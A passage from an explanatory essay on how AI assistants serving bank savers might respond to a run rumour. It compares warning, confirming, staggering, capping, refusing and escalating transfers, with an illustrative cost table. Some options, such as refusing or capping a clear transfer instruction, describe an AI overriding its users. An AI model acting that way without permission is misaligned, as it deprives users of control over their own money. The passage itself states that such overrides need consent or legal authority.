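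Reid and colleagues make a distinction that helps in deciding who should act. They separate systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations run under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. The less control any one organization has over a system, the more its safety depends on shared rules and public infrastructure. If one provider serves all the savers, it can change every copy of the assistant, but if five providers serve them without shared rules, none can protect the bank alone.

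A law could require every provider to follow the same rule, so providers would not need a private agreement and none would be at a disadvantage from acting alone. It would also give the decision to a body that the public can hold to account. But laws take time to write, and China's stock market circuit breaker shows that an official rule can make matters worse.

Until such a mandate exists, a provider has a good case for warning savers, asking them to confirm unusual transfers and alerting the supervisor. It can stagger transfers when users have left the timing open and know it may do so. It needs the user's permission or legal authority to override a clear instruction to move money immediately, even if its intentions are good.

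### The savings case, option by option

The table shows what each response might do if the rumour is false. It assumes that 10% of the 300,000 savers cancel after a warning, 40% confirm when asked, and 10% transfer the money themselves after a refusal. It also assumes that a bank with several days to sell loans gets 90% of what it lent instead of 70%. These figures are only illustrative.

| Response | Savers with a second account | Savers without one | The bank |
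|---|---|---|---|
| None | All 300,000 leave with $10,000 | Get about $9,740 | Runs out of cash in 40 minutes |
| Warn, but transfer unless the saver cancels | 270,000 leave with $10,000 | Get about $9,950 | Runs out of cash in about 44 minutes |
| Wait for confirmation | 120,000 leave with $10,000 | Get $10,300 | Pays $1.2 billion from cash |
| Stagger over five days | 60,000 leave each day with $10,000 | Get about $10,210 | Has more than three days to find money |
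| Cap at $500 million a day, divided equally | Each receives $1,667 a day for six days | Get about $10,210 | Has four days to find money |
| Refuse | 30,000 leave by using the bank's app | Get $10,300 | Pays $300 million from cash |
| Hand over to the supervisor | Wait for a decision, then leave with $10,000 | Get $10,300 | Borrows $1 billion from the central bank against its loans |

Savers who have a second account but decide to stay get the same as those without one. Staggering and capping transfers also gives the bank time to disprove the rumour. If it succeeds, many savers might cancel their remaining transfers. The last row applies only if the supervisor finds the loans sound and the central bank agrees to lend.

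If the rumour is true, a cap mostly changes who bears the loss. Suppose the supervisor closes the bank after the first day of the cap. By then, the 300,000 savers have received $1,667 each, and they eventually get about $6,490 each in total. The other 700,000 get about $5,790 each. With no response, each of the 300,000 would have received $10,000 and each of the others about $3,670.

The cap therefore saves about $430 million in total, because the bank doesn't have to sell its loans in a hurry, but it costs each of the 300,000 savers about $3,500. If the savers had accepted the cap beforehand, the provider could point to their agreement. Otherwise it would have to explain why it left $8,333 of each saver's money in a failing bank after they had told it to keep the money safe.
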